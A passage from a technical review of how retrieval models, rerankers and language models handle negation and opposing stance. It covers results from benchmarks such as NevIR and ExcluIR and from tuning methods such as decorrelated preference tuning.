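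Adding "not" to an argument could have made it factually false, and the model might then have learned to detect falsehoods rather than stance. The prompt therefore told Gemini to keep the facts and deny that they support the conclusion. In the prompt's example, the original argument is that Atlantis did not exist because archaeologists have found no trace of it. The reversed argument is that archaeologists have found no trace of Atlantis, but this does not prove that it never existed.

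The table shows the effect on the 750 general claims.

| Model | Training negatives | Right side | Wrong side | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | Opposing arguments only | 62.7% | 12.4% | 25.0% |
| BGE-Large | Mixed | 67.7% | 17.3% | 15.1% |
| BGE-Large | Mixed, with synthetic | 65.7% | 23.2% | 11.2% |
| Instructor-XL | Opposing arguments only | 70.2% | 17.5% | 12.3% |
| Instructor-XL | Mixed | 65.1% | 28.2% | 6.7% |
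| Instructor-XL | Mixed, with synthetic | 63.0% | 31.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Opposing arguments only | 82.4% | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Mixed | 83.5% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Mixed, with synthetic | 84.5% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Mixed training reduced off-topic results in every model but also increased wrong-side results. For Qwen, the increase was small and the overall result improved. Instructor-XL's overall result worsened. BGE-Large returned more right-side arguments, but its wrong-side rate nearly doubled once the synthetic arguments were included.

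Sparacino and colleagues suggest that the two smaller models lack the capacity to represent both topic and stance well. This is plausible, but the smaller models may instead need more opposing pairs. The mixed set had only a third as many, because the total number of examples stayed the same. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. A fairer test would keep all 31,800 opposing pairs and add off-topic examples.

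The researchers hoped that the near-identical wording of the synthetic arguments would force the models to learn the logic of support and attack. The synthetic arguments reduced off-topic results, but they increased wrong-side results in all three models, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial.

Another way to restore the topic is to combine the tuned model's scores with those of BM25. With a 10% weight on BM25, Qwen's share of right-side results rose from 69.0% to 72.3% on the brain tumor claims, where technical terms identify the subject. On the 750 general claims, that share barely changed, and the share of wrong-side results rose from 6.2% to 8.3% because BM25 doesn't account for stance.

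### Training against wording

Blair and colleagues used hard triplets for training as well as testing, so that a model could not succeed by relying on shared wording. They call the method decorrelated preference tuning.

To create the training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o turned these opinions into triplets. For an original text a, an agreeing text p and an opposing text o, the loss is

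L = log(1 + e^−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, o)))

The loss falls as the agreeing text's score rises above the opposing text's. Training sentence-T5-XL required 750 triplets and 46 updates, and took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

| Model | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after | Natural triplets, before | Natural triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 80.0% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
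| e5-large | 26.7% | 78.7% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% | 32.8% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| all-mpnet-base | 8.2% | 27.4% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

The gains on hard triplets are large, but BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still do worse than guessing. Even when a model now ranks the texts correctly, the margin can be tiny. In the triplet about religion and politics, the tuned sentence-T5-XL scores the agreeing text at 0.81 and the opposing text at 0.79, so a program that accepts everything above a fixed threshold would usually treat the two alike.

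The model seems unlikely to have learned GPT-4o's habits rather than stance, even though GPT-4o wrote both the training and test triplets. Training on triplets rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a similar score of 80.3% on the same test. The method also tolerates some bad data. Swapping the agreeing and opposing texts in 10% of the training triplets reduced accuracy only to 77.1%, though swapping them in 30% reduced it to 64.1%.

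The much smaller gain on natural triplets is not very surprising, because shared wording is often a useful clue in real debates. A model that relies on it less corrects some errors but also gets some triplets wrong that it would otherwise have gotten right. Some natural triplets also contain too little information. When Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 of the tuned model's remaining errors, it attributed 61% to surface similarity and 21% to participants' own texts being too short or vague to reveal their preference.

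Further experiments tested which parts of the hard triplet matter. When the agreeing text kept the original wording and the opposing text changed it, as often happens in ordinary training data, accuracy on the hard triplets was only 59.3%. When both texts kept most of the wording, it was 78.9%, almost as high as with the full method. Most of the improvement on hard triplets therefore comes from using opposing text that copies the original wording. But keeping most of the wording in both texts gave 66.8% accuracy on natural triplets, compared with 68.5% when the agreeing text used new words.

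Blair and colleagues measured how well the tuned models predict people's preferences, but did not test them on search. The losses in HedgeMPNet and the topical collapse in Qwen are reasons to test a tuned model on ordinary search before it replaces the original.

### What the theorem proves

Blair and colleagues also prove a theorem about why hard triplets push a model in the right direction. The theorem covers scores that add the stance part of the cosine to λ times the nuisance part (topic and wording). Ordinary cosine has λ = 1, and a score that ignores the nuisance part has λ = 0.

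The theorem assumes that the nuisance part favors the opposing text on average, even among triplets with the same stance components. Then every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower average loss than ordinary cosine. The proof has three steps.

1. The loss is a convex function of λ, so the slope of the average loss never decreases as λ grows.
2. At λ = 0, only stance affects the ranking. Adding a little of the nuisance part helps the opposing text on average, so the loss goes up and the slope is positive.
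3. Since the slope never decreases, it stays positive all the way from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore highest at 1.

We can see this in the invented embedding with shares of 0.6 for topic, 0.3 for wording and 0.1 for stance. The similarity score of a text that agrees in new wording exceeds that of a text that disagrees in the old wording by 0.2 − 0.3λ.

| λ | Ally's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.74 |
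| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

As the last row shows, the loss continues to fall when λ becomes negative, because texts then score higher for differing from the original. At λ = −1, an exact copy of the original would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, lower than an unrelated text, which would score 0. Blair and colleagues stop training early to avoid this problem. The theorem shows which direction to move from ordinary cosine, but not how far.

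The theorem also covers only scores calculated from fixed vectors, whereas actual tuning changes the vectors. The proof doesn't rule out other ways of lowering the loss. The result doesn't carry over to natural debates, where the ally often shares more of the wording and the theorem's condition may fail.

### Reweighting the coordinates

Retraining an embedding model forces search engines to embed their whole collection again. Cao avoids this by keeping the existing vectors and giving each coordinate a weight. The method learns the weights from examples that each contain a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation.

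1. For each coordinate, calculate how much it adds to the cosine with the paraphrase, and subtract how much it adds to the cosine with the negation.
2. Average this difference over all the examples, then divide by the largest average. The result for coordinate k is vₖ, which is positive if the coordinate helps to separate paraphrases from negations.
3. Set the weight to wₖ = e^(a·vₖ) / Σ e^(a·vᵢ), where the sum covers all coordinates and a controls how strongly the weights differ.
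4. Multiply each embedding by the weights, coordinate by coordinate, and calculate the cosine as usual.

In the polar bear example, the claim was (4, 1), the negation (4, −1) and the rewording (1, 1). The first coordinate, for subject and wording, adds more to the negation's similarity to the claim than to the rewording's, so its v is negative, about −1.11. The second, for polarity, adds more to the rewording's, and its v is 1. With a = 1, the weights are about 0.11 and 0.89. They lower the negation's cosine with the claim from 0.88 to −0.62 and raise the rewording's from 0.86 to 0.95.

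Real embeddings do not separate so neatly. On the simple negation test, the weights raised the average accuracy of the eight general-purpose models from 77% to 82%. The correlation between their cosine scores and human similarity ratings fell by about one point. Users can avoid this loss in topic searches by leaving the weights off.

Weights learned from simple negation raised the average score on SemAntoNeg, which combines negation with antonyms, only from 59% to 61%. When Cao instead learned the weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the average on the remaining items reached 74%, and using 1,000 examples added one more point. The score of the larger model gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct rose from 82% to 87%. The SemAntoNeg training examples follow the same narrow pattern as the test items, so the gains may not extend to opposition expressed in other ways.

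### Learning a projection from votes

A weight can only stretch or shrink a single coordinate, but stance may depend on a combination of many coordinates. The linear maps that Blair and colleagues fitted to frozen sentence-T5-XL vectors can find such combinations. Each map L turns an embedding into 20 numbers, and the score for a participant's text a and a statement x is

U(a, x) = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

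Fitting adjusts L until the statements a participant rated higher are closer to that participant's own text than the statements they rated lower. Using more than 20 numbers did not improve accuracy.

| Method, using sentence-T5-XL | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Decorrelated tuning | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Projection for each topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |
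| Tuning, then projection | 78.0% | 87.4% |

The projection needed about 50 labeled triplets per topic to outperform the tuned model on natural triplets, and its accuracy leveled off at about 1,000. Collecting 50 triplets can take few votes, since a participant who has written one text, agreed with five statements and disagreed with five others supplies 25. But 50 triplets from two people would probably be less useful than 50 from a wider group.

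The 77.6% may partly reflect which statements are popular. Blair and colleagues divided the data by participant, so the test participants were new, but the statements may have appeared in training. In three of the eleven datasets, participants rated a fixed pool of only five to ten statements. A map could learn from the training votes that nearly everyone likes a particular statement, then use this to predict a new participant's rating. The hard triplets do not have this problem because their comparison texts are new.

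Improving the rankings also does not guarantee better groups of participants. The researchers used each version of the embeddings to cluster participants in three debates, then compared how often people approved of comments from their own group and from other groups. The average gap was 5.6 percentage points with the original vectors, 6.7 with the tuned ones and 6.6 with the projection. The projection's advantage over the original vectors could be due to chance.

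### Looking for concentrated differences

*SparseCL* changes both the vectors and the measure used to compare them. It trains an encoder so that the vectors of contradictory texts differ mainly in a few coordinates, a pattern that Hoyer sparsity can detect. It aims to find texts that contradict a claim, rather than to place agreeing texts close together.

Blair and colleagues tested a *SparseCL* model based on BGE, which scored 57.2% on the natural triplets, slightly below BGE-large's 59.2%. However, they scored every model in that comparison with cosine similarity, which leaves out the sparsity measure that *SparseCL* depends on. The result is a reason not to use *SparseCL* vectors with cosine similarity alone, but it is weak evidence of how well the full method finds contradictions.

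### What the repairs reveal about the cause

The projection's success is strong evidence that sentence-T5-XL's vectors contain stance information but that wording outweighs it, because no linear map could do so well on the hard triplets if that information were missing. The tuning results also support this, since 46 updates are more likely to bring out something the model already represents than to teach it about dozens of political issues.

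Blair and colleagues suggest that a projection fitted to natural votes also picks up some wording, because wording helps to predict those votes, and that this causes errors on the hard triplets. The projection's remaining errors do not measure how much information the embeddings lack. Tuning the model first would reduce the influence of wording, which could explain why tuning and projection together reach 87.4%.

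It is less clear why weaker models fail. Three methods improved all-mpnet-base, but none made it reliable. It reached 46% on SemAntoNeg with Cao's weights, 27% on the hard triplets after decorrelated tuning and 41% on NevIR as HedgeMPNet. Its vectors may contain less information about opposition, or these methods may be poor at bringing it out. Fitting a projection to its original vectors would help show which explanation is right, but Blair and colleagues fitted projections only to sentence-T5-XL and its tuned version.

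Even if the embeddings contain the information, finding it requires labels. An online consultation already collects votes that can serve as labels, so learning a projection for each topic is practical. A fact-checking search engine has no votes from which to learn a projection, and every query may contain a new claim. Blair and colleagues propose using a language model to generate hard triplets for each new topic instead. The quality of the embeddings would then depend on how well that model can tell agreeing texts from opposing ones.

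## Comparing two texts together instead of separately

Even a retrained embedding model computes each text's vector without access to the text it will be compared with. Models that process two texts together don't have this limitation. On NevIR, a test of negation in search, most embedding models score between 7% and 23%, while the best language model in a 2025 comparison scored 77%. But processing the texts together explains only part of that gap. Some models that do so score no better than guessing, and differences in training matter at least as much.

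### What joint reading makes possible

One NevIR passage says that steel replaced nickel in coins in the late 20th century, "except in the United States and Canada". The query is "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" A cross-encoder can match the two.

1. Software joins the query and the passage into one input, with a marker at the start and another between the two texts.
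2. Attention within the passage lets "except" change the vectors of "United States" and "Canada", so that they carry the information that steel did not replace nickel there.
3. Attention between the texts lets "did not replace" in the query draw on those vectors and register that the exception answers the question.
4. The marker at the start gathers information from both texts into its own vector, h.
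5. The model calculates the score as w · h + b, where w and b are numbers it learned in training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this formula for cross-encoders. The design allows steps 2 and 3 but doesn't guarantee them, because a model may have learned to use attention mainly to find matching words.

A bi-encoder can also carry out step 2, but it then has to compress the passage into a vector without seeing the query. NevIR passages average about 115 words and make many claims, and a later query could ask about any of them. Suppose the polarity of 20 claims takes up a fifth of the vector's squared length, in equal shares. Reversing one claim then flips the sign of components that make up only 1% of the squared length, so the original and reversed passages have a cosine of 0.98. A cross-encoder reads the query with the passage, so it only needs to work out the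 polarity of the claim in the query.

This compression doesn't necessarily lose the information needed to detect a given claim, because a query vector that emphasized the right coordinate could still detect the 1%. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that compression necessarily loses information specific to the query, which becomes more plausible as passages get longer and contain more claims.

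### Two passages and two opposite queries

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) uses pairs of paragraphs from an earlier dataset in which people had edited a text to undo a negation or change what it applied to. In the edited nickel passage, steel replaces nickel "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas". For each paragraph, paid workers then wrote a query that only that paragraph could answer. The second nickel query is about which countries did replace nickel.

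The workers could not use words that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so a model cannot succeed by matching words. TF-IDF, a word-counting method similar to BM25, scores 2%. The benchmark has 2,556 pairs, 1,383 of them for testing.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Some algebra shows why this is hard for a bi-encoder. Let q₁ and q₂ be the query vectors, d₁ and d₂ the vectors of the matching passages, and D = d₁ − d₂. The model is right on both queries when q₁ · D is positive and q₂ · D is negative. If m = (q₁ + q₂)/2 is the part that the queries share and h = (q₁ − q₂)/2 is half their difference, both conditions hold exactly when

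h · D > |m · D|

The right side measures how much higher the model scores one passage regardless of the query, and the left side measures how much the query changes that gap. The two queries share most of their words, so h is much shorter than m. If the cosine between their embeddings is 0.9, m is more than four times as long as h. Unless m is almost at right angles to D, the model will pick the same passage for both queries and score zero for the pair. A cross-encoder can also score one passage higher regardless of the query, but it processes each query and passage together to calculate each of the four scores, so the scores don't have to come from the same four vectors.

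*NSFL* increases the weight of h. It replaces a passage's score for the negated query with twice that score minus its score for the opposite query, which changes m − h to m − 3h. This raised the pairwise accuracy of embedding models by 19 to 25 percentage points, so the vectors must contain some usable information about negation that the ordinary score underweights. However, the method needs both queries, and a person searching normally types only one.

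### Scores in the 2025 comparison

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer models.

| Type of model | Pairwise accuracy (chance 25%) |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| 15 bi-encoders | 6.5% to 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B, also a bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| ColBERT, two versions | 12.8% and 19.8% |
| 11 cross-encoders | 24.9% to 65.2% |
| Five open language models with up to about 8 billion parameters | 11.4% to 46.3% |
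| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | 77.3% |

The newest of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini, came out in early 2025, so the table is more useful for comparing designs than for judging what today's language models can do.

The language models also had an advantage over the cross-encoders because they could compare the two passages directly. They received the query and both passages in one prompt and had to rank the passages, while a cross-encoder scores one passage at a time. A model can still score high without comparing passages. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, trained language models to write out their reasoning about a single passage before judging whether it was relevant. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 70.1%, the same as GPT-4o.

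ColBERT falls between a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. It processes the texts separately but keeps a vector for every token. For each query token, it finds the highest similarity to any passage token, then adds up these values. In the examples that Weller and colleagues inspected, a negation word in the passage was never the best match for a query token, so it contributed nothing directly to the score. ColBERT's low scores suggest that it matters whether words in one text can change how the model interprets the other, as well as whether each text is compressed into one vector.

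GritLM is a bi-encoder, yet it did better than several cross-encoders. Its developers trained the same model to embed and generate text. Van den Elsen and colleagues suggest this may have improved its handling of negation, but they did not test that explanation.

No model comes close to the human score of 100%, but that score comes from three people who each ranked the same ten test pairs. A later check suggests that 100% may not be the right ceiling. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 76 NevIR queries reviewed by hand. The two passages were judged equally good for 19 queries, and four were left undecided. Of the 52 clear preferences that could be compared with the official answer, five differed from it.

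### Queries that exclude something

NevIR mostly tests negation inside passages, while *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests queries in which users state what they do not want. One query asks who was involved in the 2001 film *Blow* aside from Bob Dylan. The right document describes the film, and the wrong one describes a Dylan song that features in it. ChatGPT wrote the queries from pairs of related documents, and 17 people checked and corrected the 3,452 in the benchmark. A model passes if it ranks the right document higher, so random guessing scores 50%.

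Reading the two texts together helps much less here. Eleven cross-encoders scored between 50% and 71%, and eleven bi-encoders scored between 54% and 69%. In the closest comparisons, cross-encoder versions of the search model RocketQA beat bi-encoder versions trained on the same data by 5 and 9 points, but the cross-encoders were also about 50% larger.

One reason may be that the query contains the excluded name. A model that gives high scores to matching words will rank a document about Bob Dylan highly, whether it processes the query and document together or separately. ColBERT is especially prone to this error because "Dylan" in the query perfectly matches the name in the wrong document, and "aside from" cannot subtract that match from the total score. Even after training on ExcluIR's data, ColBERT reached only about 60%.

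### Training on negation

Training on just the 948 pairs in NevIR's training set raises scores a lot. In experiments by van den Elsen and colleagues, the bi-encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, and the cross-encoder MonoT5-base rose from 34.9% to 71.3%. ColBERT reached about 50%. The open language model Mistral-7B started 11 points ahead of MonoT5-base but finished at about the same level.

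The researchers then tested the models on ExcluIR to find out whether they had learned negation or only the patterns in NevIR. Only MonoT5-base improved. Training on ExcluIR and testing on NevIR gave the same result. Training on both datasets together brought every model close to its best score on each.

Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute MonoT5's success to its large size and to reading the query and document together. Neither can be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B did not transfer, although it is about 30 times larger and also reads the texts together. The researchers tested only one model of each type, so the result may be due to something specific to MonoT5 or to how they trained Mistral.

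The training also worsened ordinary search on 500 MS MARCO queries, as measured by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.

| Model | When training stopped | NevIR | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | Best NevIR score | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | Best average of both tests | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| MonoT5-base | Best NevIR score | 71.3% | 0.16 |
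| MonoT5-base | Best average of both tests | 71.6% | 0.30 |

Stopping training at a better point prevented much of the damage and barely reduced performance on negation. Otherwise, the bi-encoder was nearly useless for search. In one example, it no longer matched the name in a query and returned passages about other well-known people. This resembles the topical collapse that Sparacino and colleagues found after training on opposing arguments. The cause may be similar, since both passages in a NevIR pair are always on the right topic.

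Mistral-7B kept its ordinary search performance, but the evidence is limited to 87 queries, all of which had a relevant passage among BM25's top 30 results.

### Joint reading without understanding

Several models that read both texts together still fail. Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, scored 11.4% on NevIR, less than half the score expected from guessing. It may have kept the passages in the order the prompt listed them, which would score zero if that order was the same for both queries. Van den Elsen and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

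Reading both texts together doesn't help if training has taught the model to treat the difference between them as unimportant. The cross-encoder stsb-roberta-large scored 24.9% on NevIR and 50.3% on ExcluIR, about chance on both. It was trained on the kind of human similarity ratings that count a sentence and its negation as partly similar because they share a topic.

In Weller and colleagues' analysis of errors on NevIR, cross-encoders, especially those trained on natural language inference, tended to rank the passage with the negation first for both queries. Bi-encoders ranked each passage first about equally often. Ranking the negated passage first for both queries shows that a model has detected "not" but hasn't correctly connected it to the query.

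The clearest failure involves stance. Sparacino and colleagues searched for arguments on one side of a claim, then reordered the results with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which reads the query and each argument together.

| Embedding model that found the arguments | Wrong side, before reranking | Wrong side, after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% | 38.5% |
| Tuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 2.0% | 35.3% |

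The tuned model had ranked arguments from the requested side above opposing ones. The reranker moved many of the opposing arguments back up, and the share of results from the requested side fell from 95% to 64.5%, not far above the untuned model's 59.7%.

Sparacino and colleagues blame word associations that the reranker learned in training. A simpler explanation is that its developers trained it to judge relevance, and an argument against a claim is relevant to that claim. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Adding a reranker to a search engine that confuses opposing arguments may not solve the problem, and it can undo an earlier fix.

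### How much comes from joint reading?

The NevIR results include several comparisons in which one factor changes and most others stay about the same.

| What changes | Models compared | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate to joint reading | RocketQA v2, 85 million parameters | 7.8% → 22.4% |
| Separate to joint reading | RepLlama and RankLlama, both built on Llama 2 7B | 13.0% → 31.6% |
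| Size | MonoT5, from 61 million to 2.85 billion parameters | 27.7% → 50.6% |
| Original training | BGE-reranker-base and Jina reranker v2, both about 275 million parameters | 32.2% → 65.2% |
| Further training on NevIR | multi-qa-mpnet-base, a bi-encoder | 11.1% → 50.1% |
| Further training on NevIR | MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder | 34.9% → 71.3% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | 70.1% → 76.9% |

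Reading two texts together adds 15 to 19 points in the two closest comparisons, but this only raises the models from well below chance to about chance. In the MonoT5 family, the largest model scores 23 points higher than the smallest, but it has 47 times as many parameters.

Training makes the biggest difference. The two rerankers in the fourth row have the same design and nearly the same size, but one scores twice as high as the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect the Jina model saw more or better examples of negation, but they could not check this because they had no information about its training data.

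Reading two texts together also seems to raise the performance a model can reach through training. Training on the same 948 pairs improved the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder by similar amounts, and the cross-encoder was still 21 points ahead. The cross-encoder has about twice as many parameters, so size may explain some of that lead.

Examples and instructions help only some models. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's score by about seven points and lowered Mistral-7B's by about the same amount. Training a model to reason before answering may help more. Rank1's 7-billion-parameter version scored 65.1%, while RankLlama, with the same number of parameters and training data from the same collection, scored 31.6%. But Rank1 started from Qwen 2.5, a newer language model than the Llama 2 that RankLlama started from, and no comparison shows how much of the gap comes from the reasoning.

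### Reranking in a complete search

NevIR gives a model the two relevant passages, whereas a search engine first has to find them. A model could rank the right passage above its near-copy but still rank both low in the search results. Bian and colleagues tested for this in October 2026 by searching a collection of 2,081 NevIR passages.

They combined the results of an embedding model, BM25 and a third search method into one ranked list for each query. The language model Qwen3-14B then graded each of the top 20 passages separately on a scale from 0 to 4. A passage got 0 if it was unrelated, 1 if it contradicted a condition in the query and 4 if it explicitly met every condition. When two passages had the same grade, the original search score decided their order.

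| Method | Right on both queries | Right on a single query | Average rank of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 10.8% | 52.3% | 4.0 |
| Ranker trained only on NevIR pairs | 21.2% | 56.6% | 92.3 |
| Search, then BGE cross-encoder | 43.4% | 69.8% | 3.0 |
| Search, then Qwen3-14B | 59.0% | 77.5% | 3.1 |

The ranker in the second row combined search scores and word-matching features, and it was trained only to choose between the two passages in each pair. It chose correctly more often than the search alone but ranked both passages so low that few users would see them. The two rerankers improved both the choice and the position.

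BGE corrected more of the search engine's mistakes than Qwen did, 788 compared with 753. But it also reversed 310 correct rankings, while Qwen reversed only 65.

Qwen gave both passages the same grade for 27% of the queries, and these ties produced 61% of its remaining failures. In most of the ties, both passages got a 4, the grade for explicitly meeting every condition, even though only one was supposed to. The search score then picked the right passage 49% of the time. When the grades differed, Qwen was right 92% of the time.

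The tie-breaking also contributed to the 59.0%. In a separate run, where Qwen graded only the two passages in each pair and ties counted as failures, it scored 48.2%. A reranker could compare two passages side by side when their grades tie, but Bian and colleagues did not test this. They also warn against comparing these figures with published NevIR scores, because their method includes the search and leaves out queries for which the search did not find both passages.

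### Grouping a model's answers by meaning

Joint reading also competes with cosine similarity in estimating how confident a language model is. If a model gives the same answer every time someone asks a question, it is probably more certain than if its answers vary. Software can therefore sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure how spread out the groups are. A common measure is entropy:

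H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France five times. Two answers are "Paris", one is "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", and two are "Madrid". The correct grouping has three answers for Paris and two for Madrid, so the entropy is 0.67. A method that put all five in one group would get 0 and treat the model as certain. A method that separated the long Paris answer from the two short ones would get 1.05 and overstate the uncertainty.

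Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that cosine similarity tends to group contradictory answers together, while entailment tends to separate equivalent ones. They changed the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, and a general embedding model still gave each original and its contradiction an average cosine of 0.91. Entailment methods use an NLI cross-encoder to group two answers if each entails the other. This separates "Paris" from "Madrid" when the question is about the capital of France, but the cross-encoder gave correct answers of very different lengths an average score of only 0.29. "It is Paris" doesn't strictly entail a full sentence about the capital of France, although both give the same answer.

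The researchers then tested how well each method predicts which answers are wrong, using six models and six datasets. The score is the chance that the method assigns more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| How the answers are compared | Average score | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, with entropy over groups | 0.61 | 1.18 seconds |
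| Entailment probabilities, with a more complex measure of spread | 0.68 | 1.23 seconds |
| Cosine, general embedding model | 0.68 | 0.03 seconds |
| Cosine, embedding model trained for this task | 0.76 | 0.03 seconds |

Entailment has no overall advantage here, despite processing the answers together. The first three rows use different measures of spread, so they do not compare entailment and cosine directly. But when Hoche and colleagues kept the entropy measure from the first row and replaced only the NLI model with their own embedding model, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.73.

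That embedding model was trained on sampled answers to the same question. Training moved the embeddings of two correct answers closer together and those of a correct and an incorrect answer further apart. Because the answers shared a question, each hard negative was on the right topic and often had similar wording. The model also reads each answer together with the question, which identifies the fact that matters. Without the question, its score fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, so most of the gain came from the training.

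This result may not hold for opposing opinions, because wrong answers to factual questions usually name a different person, place or date, which is easier to detect than a reversed stance. The result still shows that a bi-encoder can outperform a cross-encoder when only the bi-encoder's training matches the task.

### The cost of reading every pair

Comparing 10,000 statements with each other takes 10,000 vectors if each statement is embedded separately. Reading the statements together in pairs takes 49,995,000 readings, as *Sentence-BERT* reports, because n statements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Entailment takes twice as many readings because the order of the statements matters. Comparing 20 sampled answers therefore takes 20 vectors or 380 entailment readings, which is why the entailment methods in the previous table took over a second.

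In Bian and colleagues' timings, BGE scored 55,502 pairs of a query and a passage in about six minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, scoring every pair among 10,000 similar passages would take almost four days. Qwen3-14B took about 6.5 hours for a similar number of pairs, so the same job would take about eight months.

Search engines avoid this by working in two stages. A fast method finds a short list of candidates for each query, and a slower model reads only those. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives an example where BM25 finds 100 passages and a cross-encoder selects 10, while the biomedical study reranks 30. If each of the 10,000 statements gets a list of 20, the second model reads 200,000 pairs, or 0.4% of the total. At the rates above, this would take BGE about 22 minutes and Qwen3-14B about a day.

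The second stage doesn't always improve results. In a search of research on the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the first relevant passage. BM25 alone scored 0.59. Adding a reranker with 33 million parameters lowered the score to 0.54, while adding one with about 3 billion raised it to 0.71. El Assadi and colleagues found that reranking helped on searches that require reasoning, but that on ordinary semantic search the strongest embedding model did best without it.

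The second model also cannot recover a passage that the first one missed. This is less of a problem for opposite claims, because embeddings tend to place them together. In Bian and colleagues' test, both passages were in the top 20 for 96% of the queries, but the collection was small. Near-copies can also take up places on the list that would otherwise go to other evidence. This may partly explain why Abrishamchian and colleagues found a drop in coverage after adding contradictory documents. A system that has to find both sides of many claims may therefore need a longer list, which requires more computation in the second stage.

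The number of pairs is a problem only when any statement might need to be compared with any other. If the target is known in advance, such as a single proposed law, a model can read each of the 10,000 statements once alongside that target. This would take a little over an hour at Qwen3-14B's rate and require no search stage.

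## How generative language models process negation

Generative language models had the highest scores on NevIR, but they still often give the wrong answer to a prompt that contains "not". In a 2026 experiment with six open models of about 7 billion parameters, adding "not" shifted the models' preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but they ended up preferring the right answer only about half the time. Other processes inside the model often outweigh the effect of the negation.

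### What next-word prediction rewards

A language model's loss for each token of its training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The text after "It is not a gas" differs from the text after "It is a gas", so a model that ignores "not" has a higher loss.

Suppose a text says "It is a gas" or "It is not a gas" equally often, and the next sentence says that the substance either "expands" or "melts" when heated. In this invented example, the word is "expands" 80% of the time after "It is a gas" and "melts" 80% of the time after "It is not a gas". A model that uses "not" can reach an average loss of 0.50, while a model that ignores it can do no better than 0.69, by giving each word a probability of 50%.

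The penalty for ignoring negation shrinks when negation is rare. If one sentence in ten contains "not", a model that ignores it does best by giving "expands" a probability of 74%, and its average loss is 0.57. Its loss on the negated sentences alone is 1.14, but there are too few of them to raise the average much. Real text is closer to this second case. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of Wikipedia sentences contain negation. Next-word prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking negation, but also for habits that usually work without tracking it.

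The next word after a negation often teaches a model little about negation because, as *What BERT is not* (2019) points out, almost anything can follow "A robin is not a". Later text can be more informative. Tan and Blanco trained a simple classifier on about 6,000 examples to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain negation, and it did better than chance. For example, a sentence about a locked gate might be followed by one about someone who could not open it.

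Contrastive training puts much less pressure on a model to represent negation, because developers rarely include denials among the candidates. Next-word prediction trains a model on negation whenever a passage's continuation depends on a "not", without anyone having to label the passage. The model also doesn't have to compress the passage into one vector, because later tokens can still attend to the "not".

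This is compatible with word prediction giving "hot" and "cold" similar vectors. The two words fit the same gaps, but different text tends to follow each one.

### Moving towards the right answer without reaching it

For *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has one answer for the affirmative prompt and another for the negated prompt, here "frog" and "dog". The pairs come from 162 questions, each worded in four ways.

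The test uses base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It compares the scores a model gives the two answers as its next token, so the model can't reason before answering. The model is right on a negated prompt if it scores "dog" higher than "frog".

| Model | Right on affirmative prompts | Right on negated prompts | "Not" shifts the scores the right way | Right on negated prompts, late attention disabled |
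|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

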